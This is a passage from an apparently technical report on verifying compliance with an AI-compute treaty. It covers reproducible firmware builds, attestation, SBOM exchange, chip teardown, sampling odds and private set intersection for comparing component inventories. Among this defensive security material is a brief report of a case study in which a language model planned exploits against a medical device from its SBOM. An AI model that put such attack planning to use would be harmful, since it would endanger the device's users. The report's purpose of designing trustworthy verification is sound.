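A match in step 3 shows the release came from this source code. In step 4, the inspecting party gets a build-time SBOM that it doesn't have to take on trust. If both sides use the same SBOM tool and version, any component that appears only in the inspecting party's list needs an explanation. The host party can run the same build and should get the same hash, so neither side has to rely on the other's computer.

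Ordinary builds often fail this test for innocent reasons. The compiler may insert the date or a folder name, or include files in whatever order the computer read them. Developers have to remove these differences first. The Debian project has done so for most packages in its version of Linux, so it may be feasible for the software on the analysis computers too. Vendors also sign their firmware with a private key that inspectors shouldn't have, so the comparison has to exclude the signature.

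Some components, such as the firmware in the sensor's communications module, arrive without source code. A rebuild would copy the firmware file into the finished product, and the hashes would match whatever the file contained. The module's maker would have to hand over its source code as well, or repeat the build while inspectors watched.

A faulty or malicious compiler would also produce the same result on both sides. If inspectors repeat the build with another compiler to check for this, they have to compare how the programs behave, because the files will differ.

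### Reading the firmware from the device

A successful rebuild doesn't show which firmware is inside the tap in the data centre, so inspectors can read the tap's memory chip with their own equipment and compare the hash of its contents with the hash from the rebuild. Some contents will legitimately differ between units, such as serial numbers, keys, calibration settings and stored logs. The vendor should declare in advance which areas of memory hold this data, and inspectors should check that the device never runs those areas as code.

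Many devices can also report on themselves. As the device starts, it measures each piece of software before running it, and combines the measurements into one value:

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the i-th piece of software, H is a hash function, and mᵢ₋₁ is the value so far. A change to any piece, or to their order, changes the final value. Inspectors compare the final value with a reference. This process is called firmware attestation.

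A device's report on its own firmware is weaker evidence than a direct reading because the first piece of firmware in effect measures itself. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors may need to physically scan the memory that holds this code, though ideally they would scan only the first-stage bootloader. They consider attestation relatively straightforward if the underlying firmware and hardware are already secure.

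The parties also need a way to obtain the reference value. Baker and colleagues suggest that, if the inspecting party doesn't trust the hardware designer's figures, they create the value together by emulating a compliant start-up in a protected computing environment. If the device's firmware is reproducible, the parties could probably calculate the value from the rebuilt files.

Either method establishes what was in memory at the time of the check. For AI chips, which must run approved firmware continuously, Baker and colleagues list further measures, including randomly timed queries and electricity meters. Inspectors could also query taps and sensors at random times and take a new reading after every update.

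### Build records: in-toto and SLSA

A build-provenance record describes how someone produced a file. Two open frameworks cover most of what a treaty would need.

With in-toto, the project's owner first lists the production steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of its input and output files, identified by their hashes. An inspector can then confirm that the right people signed and that the output of one step is the input of the next.

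SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the build process. At level 1, a provenance record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the steps a developer controls.

A shortened record for the invented tap might contain this:

```
file       tap-firmware.bin, SHA-256 41c7...
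builder    Northgate Build Service
source     tap-firmware repository, revision 8e02...
inputs     SealLib 4.2, LogPack 2.1, compiler 13.2
```

Inspectors can compare the inputs with the SBOM and ask about anything that appears in only one of them. They can't assume the inputs are complete, because SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness, even at level 3. The builder's name can also reveal a shared build service that neither SBOM would show. If the sensor's record lists Northgate too, the build service belongs on the dependency map.

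The record is still a statement by whoever runs the build service. Commercial customers can reasonably trust a large hosting company that has nothing to gain from a false record, but inspectors may not be able to trust a service under the host government's jurisdiction. The inspectors can follow the record to rebuild the software themselves, and if the hashes match, the operator's honesty matters much less.

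### Searching the finished firmware for libraries

If the inspecting party can't get the source code, it can look for known libraries in the finished firmware. This binary analysis can find statically linked and copied code that SBOM tools miss.

*DERED* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that used this method to find the cryptographic library OpenSSL in more than 1,300 pieces of software from vendors such as TP-Link and D-Link. Of these, 380 used a version with the serious Heartbleed flaw. These companies sell network equipment, so a similar search of network taps could well find shared libraries.

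The DERED tool compares a device's program with a compiled copy of a candidate library. It first sorts the machine instructions into seven types, such as arithmetic, comparison and data movement, and records how often each type follows another. This pattern changes less than the instructions do when a vendor compiles the same code for a different processor. The tool then compares groups of functions that call one another. Finally, it checks whether the program contains the candidate library or whether both contain code from a third library.

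Chang and colleagues tested five methods on pairs of programs built from open-source projects:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ISRD | 19.4% | 70.3% |
| LibDB | 44.1% | 81.6% |
| LibAM | 76.8% | 91.2% |
| LibDI | 84.6% | 92.8% |
| DERED | 97.2% | 98.3% |

The ranking is probably more reliable than the figures. Chang and colleagues built the test set themselves and designed it around the kind of error DERED avoids. They describe it as 300 pairs with a real match and 288 without. On such a set, a method with ISRD's recall would have a precision of at least 42% even if it wrongly matched all 288, but ISRD's reported precision is lower. LibDB's is also slightly below the minimum possible for its recall. The researchers may have counted false matches in a way they don't explain.

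Real matches would also make up a much smaller share of the pairs in an inspection than in the test. Judging by its reported figures, DERED wrongly matched about 3% of the pairs without a real match. Suppose an inspector compares the tap's firmware with 1,000 known libraries, of which it contains 20. At the same error rates, DERED would find nearly all 20 but also report about 29 that aren't there, so its precision would fall to about 40%. This estimate is pessimistic, because the pairs in the test were unusually easy to confuse. An inspector could still check 49 candidates by hand, and missing a library would be worse than reporting a false match.

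The matches that DERED discards as errors may be useful for treaty verification. In one of the paper's examples, the programs minizip and lzbench match because both contain the compression library bzip2, although neither contains the other. Chang and colleagues call this "deceptive reuse", since a security team could wrongly conclude that a flaw in one program affects the other. But an inspecting party wants to know when two devices share a component. It could compare the tap's firmware directly with the sensor's, keep these matches, and find shared code even if neither inventory lists it.

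A search against known libraries can find only what is in the reference collection. A proprietary library such as the fictional Vellum CryptoKit would probably be missing, so the treaty could require makers of critical libraries to deposit compiled copies. Comparing two devices directly can find shared code even if it is not in the collection.

### AI that rebuilds source code

Decompilation turns a finished program back into readable source code. It used to take experts so long that inspectors could have done it for only a few critical files. Koebler (2026) reported in October, in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, that AI now makes this work trivial for video games. Three weeks later, McClure (2026) reported in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some hobbyist groups had given up.

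If the same methods work on firmware, inspectors could examine the sensor's communications module without its maker's source code. They could look for copied library code, work out which functions the module uses, and compare its signing routine with the tap's. Speed would matter as much as thoroughness, because vendors update firmware and a check that took months would be out of date by the time it finished.

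Inspectors can also test decompiled code by compiling it with the original compiler and settings and comparing the result with the original firmware. If the two files are identical, the decompiled code describes the program faithfully, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Without that test, inspectors should treat the code as a lead, since an AI model could describe code that isn't in the firmware. Quality varies, and GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* reports complaints about a wave of low-effort AI work.

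Rebuilt source code lacks the original comments and usually the original names, so inspectors would still have to recognise a library from what its code does. AI could also help with this by comparing each function with public source code. None of these reports covers verification equipment, but the parties could test the idea cheaply on firmware whose contents they already know.

Vendors may object to decompilation because it can expose trade secrets, and many software licences forbid it. The purchase contract should therefore permit decompilation and limit who may see the results. Host parties may support this clause, since they could also use decompilation to look for spying functions in a tap.

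### Inspecting the circuit board

Inspectors can begin a hardware check by photographing both sides of every circuit board, taking X-ray images to see beneath the larger parts, and comparing the images with a reference board and the HBOM. This doesn't damage the device, so they can do it to every unit. A match shows that packages with the expected shapes and markings are in the expected places, but not what is inside them.

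In a teardown, inspectors take a unit apart, identify every part, and check each one against the HBOM. This measures the HBOM's recall, which is the share of the unit's parts that it lists. Inspectors can also open the communications module and find the microcontroller that the sensor vendor's list may have left out. Teardown usually destroys the unit, so inspectors can only tear down a sample.

Both sides have reasons to want these checks. Baker and colleagues propose that the host party scan taps and sensors for unauthorised additions, take apart a random sample, and oversee manufacturing and assembly. The inspecting party would use suppliers it trusts, do similar vetting, and routinely inspect a random sample of the tamper-evident enclosures. A joint teardown could serve both sides and give them a single agreed parts list.

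Baker and colleagues see the greatest need for strong hardware checks in the on-chip layer, where the host party operates chips that may come from untrusted suppliers. Scher and Thiergart say that remote checks on the location of AI chips depend on a secure supply chain, because someone has to confirm that the finished chips contain the right mechanisms and resist tampering. They are hopeful that more physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. Teardown is an example, since it requires permission and time more than new technology.

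### Matching a chip to its design

A laboratory examines a chip by removing its layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues divide the comparison into two steps. Inspectors first check that the images match the layout the designer declared. They then check that this layout matches the declared circuit, with nothing added. If they don't trust the designer, they also have to search the circuit itself for backdoors.

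The chip industry already uses these techniques to investigate faults and patent disputes, but Baker and colleagues list automatically checking a scanned chip against its design as an open research problem. Inspectors could also re-run the software that turns the circuit description into a layout, much as in a reproducible build. However, that software doesn't always give the same result twice, and processing one modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

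In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) tested the first step on real chips. They couldn't alter finished chips, so they made small changes to the design files and looked for differences between the files and microscope images of the chips. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they found 37 of 40 changes. They found every change on the 90, 65 and 40-nanometre chips but missed three on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of circuits. They also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million circuit cells, or roughly one per 3,000 cells.

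These results are more encouraging for taps and sensors than for AI chips, because microcontrollers often have features of 40 nanometres or larger, while leading AI chips have much finer ones. The test also assumed that the original design was harmless, and the images covered only the lowest layers of each chip.

Inspectors can save time by scanning only the part of a chip that holds keys or signs records. Baker and colleagues also suggest scanning the layers in parallel, each on a separate copy of the chip, which is faster but destroys more chips. If the chip contains an open-source security processor, inspectors would need to confirm that it is connected to the rest of the chip and actually performs its security functions.

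Scans could also reveal licensed circuits that two chips share, such as the random-number generator in the earlier example. An inspecting party could search the scans for matching blocks much as it searches firmware for shared functions.

Some researchers are trying to check chips without taking them apart. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a method that images the magnetic field of a running chip and uses AI to pick out chips that behave differently. The researchers tested it on programmable chips that stood in for altered ones. The method doesn't need a known good chip for comparison, and inspectors may not have one.

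### How many devices to destroy

Suppose the inspecting party has 200 sensors, someone has altered 10 of them, and inspectors choose 20 at random to take apart. The first sensor they pick is unaltered with probability 190/200. If it is, the second is unaltered with probability 189/199, and so on. The chance that all 20 are unaltered is

190/200 × 189/199 × … × 171/181 ≈ 0.34,

so the inspectors catch at least one altered sensor with a probability of about 66%. To reach 95%, they would have to destroy 51 sensors, about a quarter of the total.

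| Altered sensors among 200 | Chance of catching one, 20 destroyed | Chance of catching one, 51 destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 26% |
| 10 | 66% | 95% |
| 50 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that a teardown always reveals an alteration. If it reveals nine out of ten, the 66% falls to 62%, and if it reveals only half, to about 40%. Better laboratory work can therefore help as much as a larger sample.

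The last row matters most for finding shared components. If the sensor's design includes a microcontroller that the HBOM omits, every unit contains it, and one careful teardown will reveal it. Inspectors need large samples only when they suspect that someone altered some units and not others. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* warns that this can happen within one batch of chips, so a few clean samples don't show that the rest are unaltered.

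When there are many devices, the number inspectors need to sample depends almost entirely on the share that someone has altered. If that share is 5%, destroying 59 devices to inspect them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device, whether there are 20,000 devices or two million. If the share is one in a thousand, inspectors need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. This matters because Baker and colleagues expect that precise verification might require a tap or sensor for every AI chip, which could mean millions of devices.

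Random selection protects the inspectors only if the vendor can't predict it. The parties could order more units than they need and, after delivery, draw lots to decide which to install and which to take apart. They should draw from every production batch, because suppliers may change parts between batches. Drawing lots before installation also avoids a dispute, since a host party may refuse to let a tap leave the building once it has recorded confidential data.

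### What nuclear inspectors learned about trusted equipment

Nuclear arms control has dealt with the same problem for more than thirty years. To confirm that an object is a warhead, inspectors want to measure its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal design secrets. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, hides the data, and shows only pass or fail.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two separate requirements. The host needs to check that the device leaks nothing, which is called certification, and the inspectors need to check that the result reflects a true measurement, which is called authentication. In Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Glaser explains that authentication is hard when the host controls everything, because the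 host can build "a machine that always gives you a green light".

Governments have tried to solve this by developing the equipment together. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on information barriers in the Trilateral Initiative. The United Kingdom and Norway started a joint project in 2007, the first between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. It produced two prototypes and published their software and circuit diagrams.

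Kütt and Glaser list the processors and operating systems in eight prototypes, and the list works as a small dependency map:

| Prototype | Processor | Operating system |
|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Intel 186, programmable chip | Custom |
| AMS/IB (Trilateral Initiative) | Intel 386SX and 486DX | ROM-DOS 6.22, Windows |
| NG-AMS | x86 for measuring, 8051 for the barrier | Windows XP, custom |
| TRIS | 586 | ROM-DOS 6.22 |
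| NG-TRIS | AMD 586, programmable chip | ROM-DOS 6.22 |
| UK–Norway | ATmega 2560 | Custom |
| IBX | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | Linux |
| IBX II | MOS 6502 | Apple IIe built-in software |

Three of the eight used the same version of ROM-DOS. Two of these, TRIS and NG-TRIS, were versions of one system, but the third, AMS/IB, took a different approach to measurement. A flaw in ROM-DOS could therefore have affected both approaches. The overlap wasn't a mistake, because no one planned to use these prototypes as independent layers, but it shows that specialised verification equipment can share ordinary commercial components.

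The list also shows how hard it is to keep a device open to inspection. IBX ran open-source software, but its processor, its circuit board and part of its programmable chip's configuration were proprietary. Kütt and Glaser conclude that all the systems before IBX II relied on fairly complex hardware or software, although most of the projects aimed for simplicity.

Some information barriers in warhead verification compare each object with a template from a trusted reference warhead. Inspectors can obtain the reference by choosing a warhead at random from those on missiles or other delivery systems, where the host is unlikely to keep fakes. AI inspectors could similarly choose one sensor at random, image it, take it apart, and use the images as the template for all the others.

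Kütt and Glaser's solution was to use a very old processor. Their prototype, IBX II, runs on an Apple IIe, whose 6502 chip dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Enthusiasts have mapped the chip's whole circuit from photographs and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. The 6502 has little capacity for hidden functions, and nobody who made one forty years ago could have planned to defeat a device that didn't yet exist. In tests, the prototype detected subtle differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes.

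Old processors reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that a computer with an old processor still runs stored software, which someone has to authenticate. It adds that inspectors can't yet completely examine modern digital chips, whose features are smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre, and it proposes an information barrier built from analog circuits instead. The Bochum results don't contradict the claim about inspecting chips, because they covered only part of each chip and depended on a trusted design.

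When Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019, almost thirty years of research had not produced an information barrier that both hosts and inspectors accepted. One advantage of AI verification devices is that the inspecting party can buy and dismantle as many as it can afford before any of them handles secret data.

Simple hardware would suit some AI verification devices better than others. IBX II could record at most about 20,000 radiation events a second, which might be enough for a basic power logger. According to Baker and colleagues, a network tap between AI servers has to handle around 100 gigabytes a second, far more than a processor as old as IBX II's could manage. Harack and colleagues propose narrow-purpose verification hardware, and a tap could apply the same idea by using a fast chip to copy the data and a much simpler one to sign the records. Inspectors could then concentrate their most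 demanding checks on the simple chip. If the sensor used the same signing chip, that chip would be a shared component, but both sides could examine it in full.

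## Exchanging inventories between rival states

The inspecting party needs a component list for each layer to find out which components the layers share. But a hostile reader can also use a full list to learn which flaws to look for, and a vendor's competitors can use it to identify the vendor's suppliers. Each party therefore has reasons to want the other's inventories and to withhold its own.

The conflict is sharpest over AI chips. The host party's chips may also run in military or intelligence systems unrelated to the treaty, and an inventory of their firmware would describe those systems too. Taps and sensors are less of a problem because they do only one job and both parties will probably take samples apart anyway.

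### Does an SBOM help an attacker?

Critics of SBOMs often call them a roadmap for attackers. The standard reply comes from NTIA's *SBOM Myths vs. Facts* (2021), which concedes that attackers can use SBOMs but argues that defenders gain far more. Indiscriminate attacks such as WannaCry in 2017 needed no advance knowledge of their victims. Attackers also have tools for identifying components, while the same work is often difficult or even unlawful for defenders.

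Some evidence now supports the critics. *SBOM Transparency v. Exposure* (Yuran, 2025) describes a case study in which Deng, Yang and Rushanan took the SBOM of a real medical device and removed identifying details. A language model looked up known vulnerabilities in the listed components and planned an attack, which the researchers tested in an isolated environment. *zkSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) puts the study's exploit success rate at 77%. The plans often worked, but the figure doesn't measure how much harder the attack would have been without the SBOM. The case study recommends giving regulators, hospitals and the public different versions of an SBOM.

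NTIA's reply is weaker when the reader is a hostile state. WannaCry spread indiscriminately, but a state trying to defeat one particular device gains a lot from knowing exactly what the device contains. It may also know of unpublished flaws, and it could use an inventory to find where to exploit them. NTIA's argument about defenders depends on many customers using the SBOM to protect themselves, whereas a verification device has few users, and one of them may be the attacker.

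The reply still works for a device that both parties can open. If the host can take a tap apart and search its firmware, the SBOM saves the host some time but reveals little it couldn't find out on its own. Withholding the SBOM would then mostly hurt the side that wants to compare the tap's components with those in other equipment.

Another objection is that SBOMs could expose trade secrets. NTIA answers that an SBOM lists components but contains no code or algorithms. That doesn't help a vendor whose secret is the list itself. *VeriSBOM* (Castiglione, Ebrahimi and Khakpour, 2026) describes a customer who reads the SBOM, finds the specialist firm that made the important part, and buys from it directly. According to Sorger and colleagues, Cisco gives customers SBOMs on request but treats them as "proprietary and confidential".

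### Four arrangements

The parties could exchange their full inventories, exchange them with some entries hidden, give them to a joint body, or use private set intersection, a protocol that reveals only the entries two lists share. The comparison below is an inference about how each option would work under a treaty.

| Arrangement | What each party learns | Whom it must trust | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
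| Full exchange | The other side's whole inventory | The other side, not to misuse it | The reader plans an attack, and nobody can take the list back |
| Joint technical body | The overlaps that the body reports | The body's staff and computers | One leak exposes every inventory |
| Selective disclosure | The entries left readable | The owner, and whoever issues the keys | The shared component is among the hidden entries |
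| Private set intersection | The matching entries and the length of the other list | The other side, to enter its real list | An omitted or differently named component produces no match |

Exchanging full inventories suits devices that both parties will inspect anyway, especially if the designs are open source. It also allows the most thorough comparison, because each side can look at near matches and ask about them.

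A joint body could compare the two lists without showing either state the other's. Its staff could recognise that Vellum CryptoKit used to be SealLib, ask a vendor about a gap, and report only the overlap. Nobody can do this under the other two arrangements, because nobody sees both full lists.

Combining the inventories is dangerous because it puts everything that each state wanted to hide in one collection. The parties could reduce the danger by keeping the inventories on computers with no network connection and encrypting each file so that opening it takes a key from each side. Those computers would also need inventories, since a flaw in them could expose or alter the whole dependency map.

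### Encrypting some of the fields

*Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange* (Abu Ishgair, Okafor and colleagues, 2025) describes Petra, a prototype for selective disclosure that encrypts the fields of an SBOM separately. The vendor decides which kinds of reader may open each field, and a central service issues the matching keys. For example, a licence auditor might see component names and licences but not versions.

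Petra also computes hashes over the whole SBOM, so a reader can check that nobody has altered the parts it is allowed to read. But the reader can't tell if someone has removed an entry it couldn't decrypt. The SBOM's structure also stays visible, so a reader can estimate how many components there are.

The main difficulty for a dependency map is that Petra's encryption is randomised by design, so the same library in two SBOMs produces two unrelated pieces of encrypted text. This stops a competitor from linking the SBOMs, but it would also stop an inspecting party from finding an overlap among the hidden entries. Petra allows for trusted verifiers who can read everything, and one of these could make the comparison. In a treaty, that verifier would in effect be a joint body.

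The key service would be just as sensitive. Its master key can produce a key for any field, so a state that controlled the service could read every inventory.

A treaty could use selective disclosure to hide details that don't affect the search, such as prices or licensors' names, while keeping component names and hashes readable. The vendor would have to mark each hidden field as withheld rather than unknown. CISA accepts access controls on SBOMs but says they should not prevent sharing between authorised parties.

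### Why hashing the names is not enough

More simply, each side could hash its component names and send only the hashes. Matching hashes would reveal the shared components, and the rest would look like random text.

Exchanging hashed lists fails because the receiver can guess the entries. It can download the names of all the public packages, hash each one, and look for the results in the other side's list. Castiglione and colleagues consider a registry with a million packages and about 100 versions of each. An ordinary computer could hash all 100 million or so entries in minutes. Some fields are much easier to guess. Abu Ishgair and colleagues count only 677 possible values for a licence on the standard SPDX list.

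The usual defence is a salt, a random value added to each name before hashing. If each side keeps its own salt secret, the other can't test guesses, but the same library has a different hash on each side, so the lists can't be compared. If both sides use the same salt, they can compare the lists, but each can also test guesses against the other's hashes.

### Private set intersection with six entries

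Private set intersection avoids this problem by having both sides help disguise every entry. The version below is one of the simplest. The inspecting party has a list of three components from the network tap, and the host party has a list of three from the on-chip attestation system. Both lists include SealLib.

1. The parties agree how to write each name, and use a public hash function to turn the names into numbers.
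2. Each party picks a secret number. Here the inspecting party picks 3 and the host party picks 5.
3. The inspecting party raises each of its numbers to the power 3, divides by 47, and sends the remainders to the host party.
4. The host party raises those remainders to the power 5, divides by 47 again, and returns the results in the same order. It also does this to its own three numbers and sends them in shuffled order.
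5. The inspecting party raises the host party's numbers to the power 3, takes the remainders, and compares the two sets.

| Component | Whose list | Number from the hash | After the owner's power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealLib | Inspecting party | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| LogPack | Inspecting party | 4 | 17 | 34 |
| Messaging package | Inspecting party | 16 | 7 | 28 |
| SealLib | Host party | 2 | 32 | 9 |
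| Report formatter | Host party | 42 | 24 | 6 |
| Boot code | Host party | 14 | 3 | 27 |

The method works because the order of the powers makes no difference:

(x³)⁵ = (x⁵)³ = x¹⁵.

SealLib therefore ends up as 9 on both sides. The inspecting party knows which of its own entries became 9, so it learns that the host party has SealLib. It also sees 6 and 27 but can't match them to names. To test a guess such as "report formatter", it would need the host party's secret power.

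With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying every power. Real systems make that search impractical by using numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent calculation on an elliptic curve.

The host party learns only that the tap's list has three entries. Each side could hide its list's length by adding dummy entries. If the treaty entitles the host party to the result too, the parties can repeat the protocol with the roles reversed. However, the side that gets its answer first could refuse to continue.

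### False lists and different names

The protocol compares whatever the parties enter. If the host party leaves SealLib off its list, the calculation runs normally and finds no overlap. Only the checks on the device can show that the list was false. Before the comparison, each side could at least sign and deposit an encrypted copy of its list as a record of what it declared.

A party can also cheat by adding extra entries to its list. For example, the inspecting party could add thousands of popular packages that aren't in the tap and learn which of them the host party uses. Limiting the length of each list would help, and a joint body could check that the entries match the vendor's signed SBOM.

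Limits on list length work badly for suppliers because the world has so few large chip factories that a party could enter them all. Private set intersection therefore gives little protection to secret factory names.

Honest parties may have more trouble with names. "SealLib" and "Seal-Lib" produce unrelated numbers, and so do two versions of the same library if the version is part of the entry. Nobody can see that two such entries were nearly the same, so the parties can't use the manual check recommended in earlier sections for doubtful matches. They would therefore need the spelling rules and the joint table of names before running the protocol, and they should leave versions out of the entries.

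Hashes of individual source files would also help if both sides have the source code, because any files that Vellum left unchanged when it renamed SealLib would still match.

Sorger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied private set intersection for sharing SBOMs, so there are no measured running times to report. An inventory with a few thousand entries needs only a few thousand cryptographic calculations on each side, which an ordinary computer should finish in seconds, though agreeing on component names would take the two states far longer.

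### What zero-knowledge systems can prove

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Trust in Software Supply Chains* (2023) proposed using one to tell a customer whether software contained a newly found flaw. Castiglione and colleagues describe that work as only a concept, but there are now two working prototypes.

In zkSBOM, the vendor gives its SBOM to an operator, who computes a short value, called a commitment, that fixes the list's contents without revealing them. The vendor repeats the calculation to check that the operator didn't change the list, then signs and publishes the commitment. A customer can later ask whether the product contains a component with a particular known flaw. The operator answers yes or no, with a proof that the customer checks against the commitment. If the list contains the component, neither the vendor nor the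 operator can produce a valid proof that it doesn't.

The design resembles a joint body whose answers both states can check. But the operator still sees the whole SBOM, and customers have to trust that the vendor wrote it honestly. Sorger and colleagues expect the operator's business interests to discourage leaks, but those interests would offer little protection if its staff worked for rival governments. The prototype also leaves out the signing, the public log and the vendor's check on the operator, so it hasn't yet shown that the complete process works.

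VeriSBOM proves that every hidden component in the list comes from an official package registry and meets a policy set by an auditor. A treaty could set the policy "not used in any other verification layer". But the proof covers only the components the vendor includes. It also relies on a registry, which may not contain copied C code or a chip maker's own firmware, and both matter a lot in verification devices.

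| System | What the reader gets | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Petra | The fields its key can open | Under 13% more storage on average; at most about two seconds to encrypt |
| zkSBOM | A yes or no about a component, with proof | 0.27 seconds to commit to 1,000 components; 4 to 9 milliseconds to make a proof; under half a millisecond to check it |
| VeriSBOM | Proof that every listed component meets a policy | Proof of about 13 KB; 80 to 95 milliseconds to check it |

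Making a VeriSBOM proof takes longer. Castiglione and colleagues report that for a library with 300 dependencies, using a much larger registry added about four seconds, less than 10% of the total time. The whole proof must therefore have taken more than 40 seconds on their laptop. That is still very short compared with an inspection, so computing time is no reason to reject any of these systems.

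Truthfully confirming that a product contains a public package can reveal other components too, because anyone can look up what that package depends on. Sorger and colleagues estimate that one positive answer reveals about 17 further components for JavaScript packages and 120 for Rust, while a negative answer reveals about one. They describe these as upper limits. Private set intersection would not prevent this leak, because it comes from the answer itself.

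This matters less in an honest search for overlaps, because if the tap and the attestation system share a package, they generally share its dependencies too, and the inspecting party is looking for those anyway. It matters much more if a party asks about packages it doesn't use, since with enough questions it could reconstruct most of the list. A treaty based on zkSBOM would therefore have to limit who may ask what.

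### A reasonable combination

The best arrangement depends on the device. The parties could exchange full inventories for taps, sensors and analysis computers, and give the AI chip inventories to a joint body. If they can't agree on a joint body, private set intersection would still find identically named components, and could serve as a first search while they negotiate. Finding no matches this way would be even weaker evidence that the devices share no components than finding none in an open search, because nobody could check for near matches.

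### After a firmware update

Every firmware update can change the dependency map, so the treaty must specify who issues the new inventory. CISA's text assigns this to the component's producer "or the SBOM author", so each could end up waiting for the other. The treaty could make the company that signs the firmware responsible, even if a consultant writes the SBOM. For the AI chips, that company would usually be the chip maker, although the host party installs the update.

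The procedure might then be:

1. The signing company sends the new inventory with the update.
2. The joint body, or the parties, compare the device with every other layer again.
3. The inspecting party approves the update, and the host party installs it.
4. Inspectors confirm that the device runs the approved version.

An urgent security fix may not be able to wait for step 2. The treaty could allow immediate installation if the inventory follows within a few days, but bar the parties from counting the affected layer as independent until someone has compared the inventory.

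Inventories can also need revision when the device hasn't changed. CISA asks for a revised SBOM when the producer or author learns something new about a component. A takeover that puts two suppliers under one owner should also trigger a revision, because it creates an overlap without changing any files.

The confidential systems complicate updates. zkSBOM needs a new commitment for each version. VeriSBOM rejects old proofs after any change to the registry or the auditor's findings. A vendor using a busy public registry might therefore have to issue new proofs constantly unless the parties agreed on fixed dates. Petra can change who may read a field without reissuing everything, but Abu Ishgair and colleagues say it still needs a way to remove outdated information.

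Repeated comparisons can also leak information. If a match appears just after the host party updates its chips, the inspecting party knows what the update added. Comparing inventories on a fixed schedule, with several updates at a time, would hide some of this information.

### An overlap in a sealed device

Suppose that, a year after installation, a corrected inventory shows that the tap, the sensor and the attestation system all contain SealLib. The tap and sensor are in tamper-evident enclosures, and the host party is using thousands of AI chips. The following steps are an inference about what a treaty could require.

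The parties should change whichever layer is easiest to change. Replacing SealLib in the tap alone would leave no single library in all three layers, without changing the AI chips. If the tap accepts signed updates, its vendor can supply firmware that uses a different library. Both sides can check the new build, and the host party can then install it without opening the enclosure. The update channel has to exist from the start, and an attacker could also use it.

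Replacing a shared chip requires physical work. Both parties would watch as inspectors removed the old unit, installed a spare built with a different chip, and sealed it. The need for such spares is a good reason to order them in the first contract. The host party may not let the old unit leave the building, so the parties would need to agree on a way to destroy its memory on site. If the overlap is inside the AI chips themselves, such as a flaw in their built-in code, it may be impossible to remove, and the parties would again have to change the tap or the sensor instead.

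If the parties announce the overlap, a host party that wants to cheat learns which component to attack. Private set intersection can let only the inspecting party learn of a match, and that party could then replace its own device before explaining why. A joint body could order several components replaced at once, so that the order doesn't reveal which one is shared.

Until the repair is finished, the inspecting party should count the affected layers as one. It could compensate with more frequent visits and staff interviews. The treaty should also set a deadline for the repair, since a host party that benefits from the weakness has no reason to hurry.
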